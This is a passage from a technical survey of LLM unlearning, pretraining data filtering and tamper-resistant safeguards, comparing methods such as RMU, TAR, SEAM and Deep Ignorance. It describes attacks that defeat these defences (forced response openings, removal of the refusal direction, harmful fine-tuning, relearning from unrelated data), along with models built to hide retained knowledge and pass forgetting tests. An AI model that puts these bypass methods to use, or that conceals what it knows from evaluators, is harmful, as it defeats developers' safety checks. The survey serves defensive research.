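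Even with better baselines, tests of the output can also miss knowledge that a model still has. Yang and Yeung built models that kept the knowledge but hid each answer they were supposed to forget by subtracting 10 from the logits of its tokens, which divides their odds by about 22,000. In 12 of 45 cases, these models passed every test that didn't involve further training.

### Gibberish that counts as forgetting

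A model can also get a perfect forgetting score because it no longer writes sensible text. In one example in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), a model trained with gradient ascent answered by repeating the word "always" endlessly. It got the best possible score on every measure of forgetting, but it answered questions it was supposed to retain just as badly. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined such collapses and found that the prompt no longer influenced what the models wrote.

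This problem affects some methods far more than others. *RA²* (2026) tested unlearned models on short-answer general-knowledge and science questions and counted the answers that were empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or GradDiff produced such text throughout. Those unlearned with RMU never did, although their answers drifted from the original model's.

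The same problem can make one unlearning method look better than another, as Reisizadeh and colleagues' test on WMDP shows. They tested versions of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU and NPO on the biology questions. At a temperature and top-p of 1, the RMU model's leakage rose clearly with more draws, both when it chose among four options and when it wrote its own answers. The NPO model stayed at 26% on the multiple-choice questions however many draws they took, and its written answers showed no leakage.

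On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guessed at random on each draw would be right at least once in eight draws 90% of the time, so a rising curve doesn't prove that RMU left knowledge behind. A flat curve at 26% means that the model kept choosing the same options rather than guessing at random. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the original model chose it 12.4% of the time, RMU 62.5% and NPO 94.2%. NPO's written answers were often incoherent or had placeholders instead of content.

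They describe this as over-forgetting but also as a sign that NPO is robust on WMDP. The second claim is too strong, because gibberish shows only that the model doesn't write the answer when it writes the whole response itself. The network may still rank the right term highly after a sensible beginning. Their WMDP test also has no retrained model for measuring how many answers a model of that size would get right from general biology knowledge.

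### Forcing part of the forgotten text

Reisizadeh and colleagues also found signs that forcing the start of a forgotten answer would help an attacker. They drew 500 answers to each question from an unlearned model and looked at the few that leaked the forgotten information. The correct answer to one question was £45.50, the price of a driving test. After "£", the model gave the digit 4 a probability of 18%, but after "£4" it gave the next digit, 5, a probability of 64%, and it gave the later digits even higher probabilities.

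But a model without the data might also finish a price correctly, because many prices end in 50. To measure how much of a forgotten answer such a model can predict, Kim and colleagues gave a retrained Llama-3.1-8B the true text of TOFU answers up to each token and asked for the next one. It was right 61% of the time, since much of every answer is grammar or repeats the question. A forced-text test that counts all tokens therefore has a high baseline, and only the remaining 39% of tokens show whether the model has the facts.

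Text that repeats itself has the same effect. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) gives models 100 characters of a song and calculates the probability of the next 100. Llama-3.1-8B gave a high probability to lyrics from a song released after its training, because parts of the song nearly repeat the text before them.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, largely avoided this problem by asking for full names. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget ten TOFU authors until it no longer named them when asked. Then they forced the opening of the answer, up to the name. This opening identified the author only by place and date of birth, which were already in the question. The model supplied the right name about 90% of the time.

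The attacker in this test needs to know only what is in the question, so the attack can give them a name they didn't already have. The test used few questions, but guessing nine full names out of ten by chance is extremely unlikely.

Yoon and colleagues explain the result by looking at which tokens the unlearning had suppressed. Answers about names nearly all begin with the same phrase, so the training suppressed that phrase most strongly and the names much less. The model had mostly learned not to begin the answer. Refusal training has the same weakness, which lets attackers defeat it by forcing the opening of a response.

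To fix this, they reword the questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the training doesn't act mostly on a single phrase. After 25 training steps with the reworded questions, the forced opening recovered 30% of the names, and with more training it recovered none. A model that had never seen these authors would almost never guess a full name, so the right target is close to zero. The rewording also made it harder to recover the names by fine-tuning.

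It is less clear what happens when an attacker looks further down the ranking. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes a method that trains under the same condition as Yoon and colleagues' test, where the model is given the true text up to each token. It narrows the gap between the most likely token and the next most likely ones, and changes the rest of the distribution little. Doing this at many positions makes sampling less likely to reproduce a whole passage word for word. For example, if the true token has a probability of at most one half at 30 positions, the chance of an exact copy is less than one in a billion per draw. But the true token may still be among the top few candidates at each position, and an attacker who can recognise it needs to make only one choice per token to recover the passage.

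## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training

After unlearning, the right answer may still rank high enough for an attacker to pick it out. If the answer was never in the training data, the network has no basis for ranking it above the wrong ones, so no sampling method will bring the attacker closer to it.

Information theory makes this precise. Let K be the missing fact, A everything the attacker already knows, W the weights, and Y all the text and probabilities that the attacker gets out of the model. However the attacker forces, bans, ranks or redraws tokens, they compute Y from W, A and some random numbers, so

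I(K; Y | A) ≤ I(K; W | A)

Each side is a number of bits of information about K beyond what A already contains. If training only suppressed the fact, the right-hand side can be large, and the attacker only needs to find a way to extract the fact. For the random 30-bit code in the earlier example, the right-hand side is zero.

Real dangerous knowledge isn't random, and leaving out the text about it rarely brings the right-hand side to zero. Permitted text may imply the missing facts or contain fragments of them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted French phrases. An attacker can also put the missing material into the prompt and have the model work on it. A model without the knowledge will also sometimes guess right.

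### The Deep Ignorance models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from ordinary data, and others from data without text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, with 500 billion of general web text followed by 50 billion with a higher share of instructional and specialised text. The filtered models repeated a little of their data to reach the same total, so any difference comes from the content rather than the amount of training.

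The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms that Llama 3.3 70B compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of all documents, pass without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents checks the rest and selects which to remove. Running the classifier took 0.83% of the computation used for training.

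The strongly filtered model's training data excluded every document that the word search flagged, with no check by the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The weakly filtered model had the same main phase, but in the final phase the classifier cleared many of the flagged documents, so only 4.96% were removed. Both models' ignorance therefore comes mostly from the word search, which was cruder than the classifier and erred on the side of removing too much.

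### What the filtered models still knew

The main test was the biology part of WMDP, whose questions cover harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues prepared two harder versions. One keeps only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and doesn't show the model the options. It calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, corrects for length, and checks whether the true answer scores highest.

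The second version is more relevant to sampling attacks. It forces each of the four candidate answers in turn and compares their probabilities, as an attacker with full sampling control could. A refusal can't affect the result, because the test supplies the answers instead of letting the model generate one. The filtered models scored at chance. Since the score is an average, they may still have learned a few of the answers, but in general their probabilities wouldn't help an attacker choose.

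Filtering did not perform best in every comparison. O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without latent adversarial training. Circuit breaking disrupts the activations behind harmful text.

| Test | Which did better |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, asked directly | circuit breaking, slightly |
| Answers scored separately, asked directly | filtering, slightly |
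| 16 solved examples in the prompt | circuit breaking |
| Optimised string in the prompt | filtering, on average |
| Altered activations, multiple choice | circuit breaking with latent adversarial training |
| Altered activations, answers scored separately | filtering |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | filtering, by a wide margin |
| Passage with the answer in the prompt | circuit breaking |

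To attack the activations, the experimenters optimised a disturbance at one of five layers until the model answered 32 practice questions correctly, then tested the disturbance on other questions. It worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple choice, but not when the test scored each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. If so, some of circuit breaking's lead on multiple choice may have little to do with knowledge. A filtered model can still gain marks by ruling out implausible options, which teaches the attacker little, while a circuit-broken model may start to fail as soon as the subject comes up.

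The two defences worked better together than separately against solved examples and altered activations. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models false information, beyond keeping them ignorant. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with false content, in one subtle and one blatant version, and mixed the rewritten versions into the final phase of training. This failed and often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because even false biology made them more familiar with the subject.

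These models had no chat training, so they had no refusals to bypass. The experiments didn't include forced openings or repeated sampling, but reading the probabilities of complete answers gives an attacker more information than either method would on the same questions.

### Teaching the knowledge back

The obvious way to restore the missing knowledge is to fine-tune on the material that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on two passes through the hazardous documents, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' biology scores, because the text contained no biology for them to learn.

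Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of 10,000 steps costs only about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, and note that building WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000.

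An attacker who has collected those documents already has the knowledge in writing, and the documents belong to A in the inequality above. The fine-tuned model may still help by explaining or combining them, which could be valuable to someone without training in biology. But this is a smaller gain than getting the facts themselves from a downloaded file.

### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

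Someone who has the right document can also paste it into the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked every question with and without the abstract. Filtering had removed the models' knowledge of the subject but not their ability to read about it, so the filtered models did well when given the abstract.

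Circuit breaking helped here. Models with both defences mostly failed to pick the right answer even when given the passage. But when the experimenters first fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology and then supplied the abstracts, none of the defences worked, alone or combined.

The scores don't clearly show how much an attacker gains this way. Claude was told to write questions that a non-expert would find trivial after reading the abstract, so a correct answer shows that the model can understand the text, which the attacker can also do. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools. The worrying case is an attacker who has material they can't interpret, such as a set of technical papers that a capable model could turn into a plan. The test doesn't measure that, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model without chat training would be a poor guide to it.

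An attacker who controls the sampler can place such material in the model's own answer as well as in the prompt. This makes little difference to a filtered model, because it wasn't refusing in the first place, but it is another variation that a circuit-broken model's training may not have covered.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents has to make an awkward choice about a long, useful article with two dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens. Their classifier gives each token *t* a mask mₜ, which is 0 for unwanted content and 1 otherwise, and training minimises

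−Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

so the model never practises predicting the unwanted tokens. In this version it still reads them as context for later ones. A stricter version also replaces them with a placeholder, so that the model doesn't see them at all.

The models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. An unfiltered model needed one seven-thousandth of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with the stricter version. To match document filtering, it needed about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

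Judging by their written answers, such a model would probably respond to a forced opening by using medical words if the prompt contained them, but almost never correctly. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another agreed that dry lips can be a symptom of heart disease.

Developers may still want a filtered model to refuse rather than give users this sort of answer. A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it wasn't trained on. After the same refusal training, models with medical tokens replaced refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused other requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. It was worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train it to refuse questions about one and try to answer questions about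 the other.

### When the filter misses something

No classifier finds all the dangerous text, and large models can learn from the few examples it misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tolerates some classification mistakes. It builds on gradient routing, a 2024 technique that steers what a model learns about a chosen subject into a reserved part of the network, which developers can later delete.

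Selective gradient masking reserves some attention heads and some units in every layer and sorts the training text into three groups. Text clearly about the unwanted subject changes only the reserved parameters. The model trains on clearly harmless text with the reserved parameters switched off, so it learns to work without them. Text that is hard to classify trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

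Gradient masking's advantage over ordinary filtering comes from how it handles uncertain text. Once the reserved parameters handle most of the unwanted subject, an unlabelled document about it mainly changes those parameters, so deleting them removes most of what the model learned from it. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. When a few Spanish stories got past the labelling, filtering quickly lost much of its effect, while gradient masking declined more slowly. The leak into the rest of the network shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but current models are far larger.

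They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and used masking to remove its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general ability, this model contained less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data, including one whose filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Training with masking took about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

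### Suppression added to filtering

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use some of the removed text as a negative example. They filter out the most medical documents, which make up 20% of all tokens, and train on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text. The ordinary steps repair most of the damage that gradient ascent does to the model's other abilities.

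Their largest model had about a billion parameters. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to make it predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million when filtering was the only defence. Three studies of this kind used RMU, an unlearning method, for comparison. The table gives the amount of fine-tuning that undid each defence as a multiple of the amount that undid RMU in the same study.

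| Defence | Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion | Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Document filtering | 6.5 to 7.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Token filtering, with placeholders | not tested | 13 | 1.5 |
| Selective gradient masking | 7.1 | not tested | not tested |
| DETER | not tested | not tested | 14 |

The columns differ too much for a single figure to summarize the strength of filtering. This is partly because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to an already filtered model, which makes it a harder standard to beat. DETER's lead also depends on the measure. On medical questions, as opposed to medical text in general, DETER and token filtering performed equally after the attack. The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the model's training data.

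DETER also loses a protection that filtering provides against an attacker who reads probabilities. Filtering alone produces the same weights whatever facts the removed documents contained. DETER trains on those documents in reverse, so its weights depend on them, and the right-hand side of the inequality is no longer limited to what the permitted text reveals. Before any fine-tuning, DETER's average loss on correct medical answers was 4.09 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.27 higher after document filtering and 3.04 after token filtering. If gradient ascent makes all medical statements equally improbable, nothing leaks. If it lowers the probability of true statements more than that of false ones, an attacker could look for the answer that is suspiciously unlikely, as with the suppressed genre in the TOFU example. The loss on correct answers alone can't show which of these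 happened, but comparing the probabilities of true and altered answers would.

### What models work out from related data

Protein language models show how much a model can infer about a subject that its developers removed from the training data. They learn by predicting hidden entries in sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights, and some exclude viral data from training as a precaution.

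Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. At the largest size, filtering out viral proteins lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in those proteins by 0.124. Performance on other proteins barely changed.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, and Rathi and Radford found the same trend in language models. But the filtered models also improved. From the smallest protein model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models thus got 36% of the benefit of scale on proteins they had never seen, presumably because viral proteins follow many of the same rules as others. What an attacker can do depends on the model's absolute performance, which kept rising, so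 the wider gap does not show that filtering protects large models better than small ones.

The average also obscures large differences between virus families. One family, which the unfiltered models predicted best, accounted for over three-quarters of the largest model's decline in predicting viral sequences. For several other families, filtering made no clear difference to predictions about mutations.

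Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. This cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model, more than for the smaller ones but still trivial. Removing the data offers little of the protection that O'Brien and colleagues hope for in this case, because the sequences come from a public database.

### Skills and attitudes

Filtering works best on facts that appear in few documents and that a model can't easily derive. Hacking is different because finding and exploiting software flaws draws on the same abilities as writing and repairing software. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are so closely tied to useful ones.

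The Chinese company Moonshot has since supplied some evidence. It removed cyberattack material from part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's own test of a model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
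| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The extra training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro added 57 percentage points, and it still added 48 without the security material. General training in programming seems to have produced most of the gain.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company removed security data from an intermediate stage of training and from reinforcement learning but kept general coding tasks. This tested filtering only in later training, so the model still had whatever K3 had learned about attacks from its original training data, and later training may have made that knowledge easier to use. Filtering all the data might have lowered the score further, though a model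 that reads and writes code this well would probably still find flaws.

Repeated sampling shrinks the difference further. Maier reports that a task counted as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a single attempt would succeed about 54% of the time without the cuts and 43% with them. The released model, which has the cuts, would then solve 94% of the tasks in five attempts, more than the version without them solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less, but an attacker can at least run each program to test it.

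Maier describes Moonshot's aim as keeping open weights from extending the limits of what AI can do in this area, which is more modest than removing the skill. If the company's figures are right, the release gives attackers little that DeepSeek's model didn't already offer. That is a defensible definition of low uplift, but it depends on what others have released, and a model can meet it while still having the skill.

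Attitudes are even harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which chat models trained on data filtered for toxicity sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model can learn to be rude or to agree to harmful requests from almost anywhere, because neither requires rare or precise information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

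### What honest users lose

Filtering is effective when it is broad, but broad filtering also removes useful knowledge. Most of these experiments removed medicine or biology, which many people would want a model to know. A real filter would target something narrower, but Casper and colleagues report that removing niche scientific topics has worked less well than removing whole domains. They also mention a test in which filtering, as OpenAI had implemented it, was ineffective for GPT-OSS. If a developer removes only the most dangerous text, the model can still reason from plenty of neighbouring knowledge, but removing that knowledge too makes the model less useful.

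Filters can also remove harmless text by mistake. Shilov and colleagues put the precision of Deep Ignorance's filter at 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology, though they warn that standard tests may miss some effects. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much removing medical knowledge damaged knowledge of biology. The average loss on correct answers to biology questions rose by 0.44 with document filtering, 0.59 with DETER and 1.01 with token filtering. Rathi and Radford, by contrast, found that token filtering preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering for the same reduction in medical knowledge.

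Removing cybersecurity material from training may hurt defenders most. Moonshot argues that open models help teams check old software that rarely gets a security review, and the material it removed was presumably useful to those teams too.

A company that keeps its weights private can restore some of the missing knowledge for selected users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users' models look it up in a database, which makes use of a weakness of filtering, that a filtered model can still use facts it is given. Roland and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, train one model with separate modules for dual-use subjects, so a provider can switch on different modules for different customers. With a module left out, models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters performed much like models trained on filtered data. The publisher of an open model can leave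 the module out of the download, but then doctors and security researchers who rely on open weights can't use it either.

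## What resistance to fine-tuning shows about sampling attacks

A model trained on filtered data resists fine-tuning because it has little dangerous knowledge to recover. Some defences leave that knowledge in the model and aim for similar resistance by making the weights hard to retrain. Fine-tuning gives an attacker more power than controlling the sampler does, so a model that withstands fine-tuning might seem certain to withstand forced openings too.

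That reasoning is sound in principle, because anyone who can fine-tune a model can also skip training and attack the sampler. A model that resists everything such a person can do therefore also resists sampling attacks. But no test covers every attack, so a defence that passes a list of fine-tuning attacks, each followed by ordinary sampling, may still fail against an easier attack that isn't on the list.

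### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed tampering attack resistance, or TAR. It starts from a model that already has some safeguard. At each step, the training program fine-tunes a temporary copy as an attacker would, measures how safe the copy still is, and adjusts the original weights to make the attacked copy safer. If θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, training minimises

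λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

The average runs over a set of simulated attacks. The retain loss keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were. Differentiating through dozens of fine-tuning steps would take a lot of compute, so TAR calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

For refusal, L_TR rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. For dangerous knowledge, it rewards high-entropy predictions, which spread probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. Tamirisa and colleagues found that maximising the attacker's loss worked badly, because the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which it fell.

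If all tokens were exactly equally likely, an attacker who reads the ranking of tokens would also fail. But TAR applies the entropy loss to a copy of the model after the simulated attack, and the published model is the version before that attack.

On hazardous biology questions, Llama-3-8B with TAR averaged 35.2% accuracy after 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for the undefended model. Guessing gives 25%. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%. The refusal version of TAR was much weaker, with 63.9% of harmful requests succeeding after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues state that they designed TAR only for attackers who fine-tune.

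### SEAM

SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) describe in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let gₐ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. A small step of harmful fine-tuning, of size η, changes the loss on harmless text by about

−η · ‖gₐ‖ · ‖g_b‖ · cos(gₐ, g_b)

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the cosine is negative and the model gets worse at harmless tasks as it learns harmful ones. SEAM therefore minimises

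L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(gₐ, g_b)

The first term makes harmful answers less likely, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

After the harshest fine-tuning in the main test, Llama-2-7B with SEAM scored below 30% on harmless tasks, down from about 51%. After gentler fine-tuning, its abilities were largely intact but it produced little harmful content. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its score on harmless tasks stays above 30%. No attack in the main test met both conditions. When the fine-tuning data covered kinds of harm that weren't in SEAM's training data, the gentlest attack met both, with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a score of 49.7% on harmless tasks.

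The cosine term matters only when someone changes the weights. Forcing the opening of a response doesn't change them, so it never triggers the damage. Any protection against sampling attacks has to come from the other two terms, which amount to unlearning and refusal training.

### Attacks that need no training

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) tested both defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. One attack removed the refusal direction by editing the weights. They tried three strengths at each of 32 layers, and counted a request as a success if any of the 96 edited models gave a harmful answer. The other forced one fixed sentence of generic agreement. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

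| Test set | Defence | No attack | Forced opening | Direction removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | none added | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | none added | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | none added | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
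| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

With its refusal direction removed, the SEAM model was almost as easy to misuse as the ordinary one. This was only partly due to the 96 attempts per request. A single edit, chosen in advance on other requests, succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests. It succeeded on only 8% of HarmBench requests, but five edits succeeded on 90%.

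TAR held up better, though how much better is unclear. Elsewhere in the paper, the same search against TAR scores 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench. Some of TAR's resistance may also come from damage to the model, whose accuracy on a general knowledge test was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model and 63.0% for SEAM.

Kuo and colleagues also used a method they call ART, which trains a model against removal of the refusal direction. They then compared both forms of tampering on BeaverTails requests, using a different judge.

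| Defence | Success after fine-tuning | Success after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART made the direction harder to remove but did nothing against fine-tuning. TAR helped more against fine-tuning, the attack it trains on. SEAM barely helped against either, although it had done very well in its developers' own fine-tuning tests. The 83% for TAR is also far above the 26% in the main test, another reason to be cautious about its apparent strength.

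These results show that the models could still write harmful answers, and that refusal was much of what stopped them. They don't show what an attacker who controls only sampling could extract, because removing the refusal direction is tampering with the model.

### Why the generic opening did so little

The forced opening added at most nine percentage points to the success rate on the defended 8B models, and nothing for TAR on HarmBench. The same opening added only four to seven points on the ordinary model, which has neither defence, so the small increases on the defended models can't be credited to TAR and SEAM.

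Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that other openings work far better on Llama-3.1-8B. In Struppek and colleagues' study of 50 models, a short generic agreement, which a model can easily follow with a refusal, was also among the weakest openings. Openings that already began giving the requested instructions did far better.

Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that optimised openings might work better. Their results don't show how TAR and SEAM would respond to openings written for each request. SEAM would probably resist them poorly, since its model readily wrote harmful answers once the refusal direction was removed.

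Even the generic opening sometimes worked on smaller models. It raised the success rate against a small Qwen model with SEAM from 1% to 34%, while removing the refusal direction reached only 16%. Against a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, the opening succeeded on 20% of requests, removing the refusal direction succeeded on 41%, and combining the two succeeded on 80%. A defence that seems adequate against each attack separately may fail when an attacker combines them.

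### TamperBench

Defences against fine-tuning often do worse in independent tests than their developers report. Developers frequently claim resistance to thousands of training steps or more, but *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which the best independently tested result was several hundred steps.

One study ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. For each pair of model and attack, it tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful while lowering its score on a general test by no more than 10%. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. The TAR defence lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but even before any attack the defended model scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

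The limit on how much ability a model can lose keeps a broken model from counting as a successful attack. Without this limit, fine-tuning could make Qwen3-8B look very harmful while its accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

Some defences worked against weak attacks. When the attack used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, a tuned version of the defence Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, neither Booster nor a version of TAR kept the score below 0.82 on any of three models. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make undoing it take a lot of resources.

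A defence that fails against fine-tuning may still withstand sampling attacks. TamperBench's attacks overcame circuit breaking, yet it held up well against the long forced openings in Yang, Zhao and Li's test. Fine-tuning can repair the activations that circuit breaking disrupts, but a forced opening can't.

### How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

Tampering tests have a different use in unlearning, where they can reveal knowledge that a model still has but no longer shows. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then attacked the resulting models with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for some of the methods.

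| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step restored more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. TAR was the exception, but its model had trouble writing fluently.

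Harmful fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of 65 model versions. Che and colleagues therefore recommend tampering tests as a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might achieve. That is sensible for a developer who wants a margin of safety, but the table also shows how far such an estimate can exceed what the tested prompts achieved. None of the prompt attacks involved control of the sampler, so a sampling attack might do better than they did.

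Fast recovery doesn't by itself prove that the knowledge was still there, because the model could have learned it again from the attacker's examples. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by splitting the unlearned facts into two sets, T and V, chosen so that knowing one set doesn't help anyone guess the other. They retrained the model on T and tested it on V, using

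recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in the original training, the rate was at least 88% for every method they tested, provided the unlearning had left the model's other abilities mostly intact. The 628 questions used for retraining contained none of the tested answers, so the model must have kept most of them. As a control, they retrained a model on invented birthdays it had never seen. It scored at most 31.2% on other birthdays, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

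The 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model with no knowledge would still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 70%, for instance, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%. That is 36.6 points above chance, or 81% of the original's 45 points.

Comparison with a reference model is another way to distinguish recovery from learning. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on the TOFU authors, along with a reference model that had never seen the forgotten authors. The scores below are for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and a higher score means the model reproduces more of the forgotten text.

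| Model | Before | Fine-tuned on retained text | Fine-tuned on forgotten text | Fine-tuned on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the text | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |

The same fine-tuning on both kinds of text took RMU to 0.755 and the reference model only to 0.082. RMU had started slightly below the reference, which made its forgetting look complete, but almost all of the difference after fine-tuning must come from information that RMU had left in the weights.

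### Recovery from unrelated material

An attacker can sometimes restore unlearned knowledge without training the model on that subject. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore a model's earlier performance. But *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few relevant examples fully restored the knowledge, while irrelevant ones did not. The examples did not need to match the subject closely, since training on biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity.

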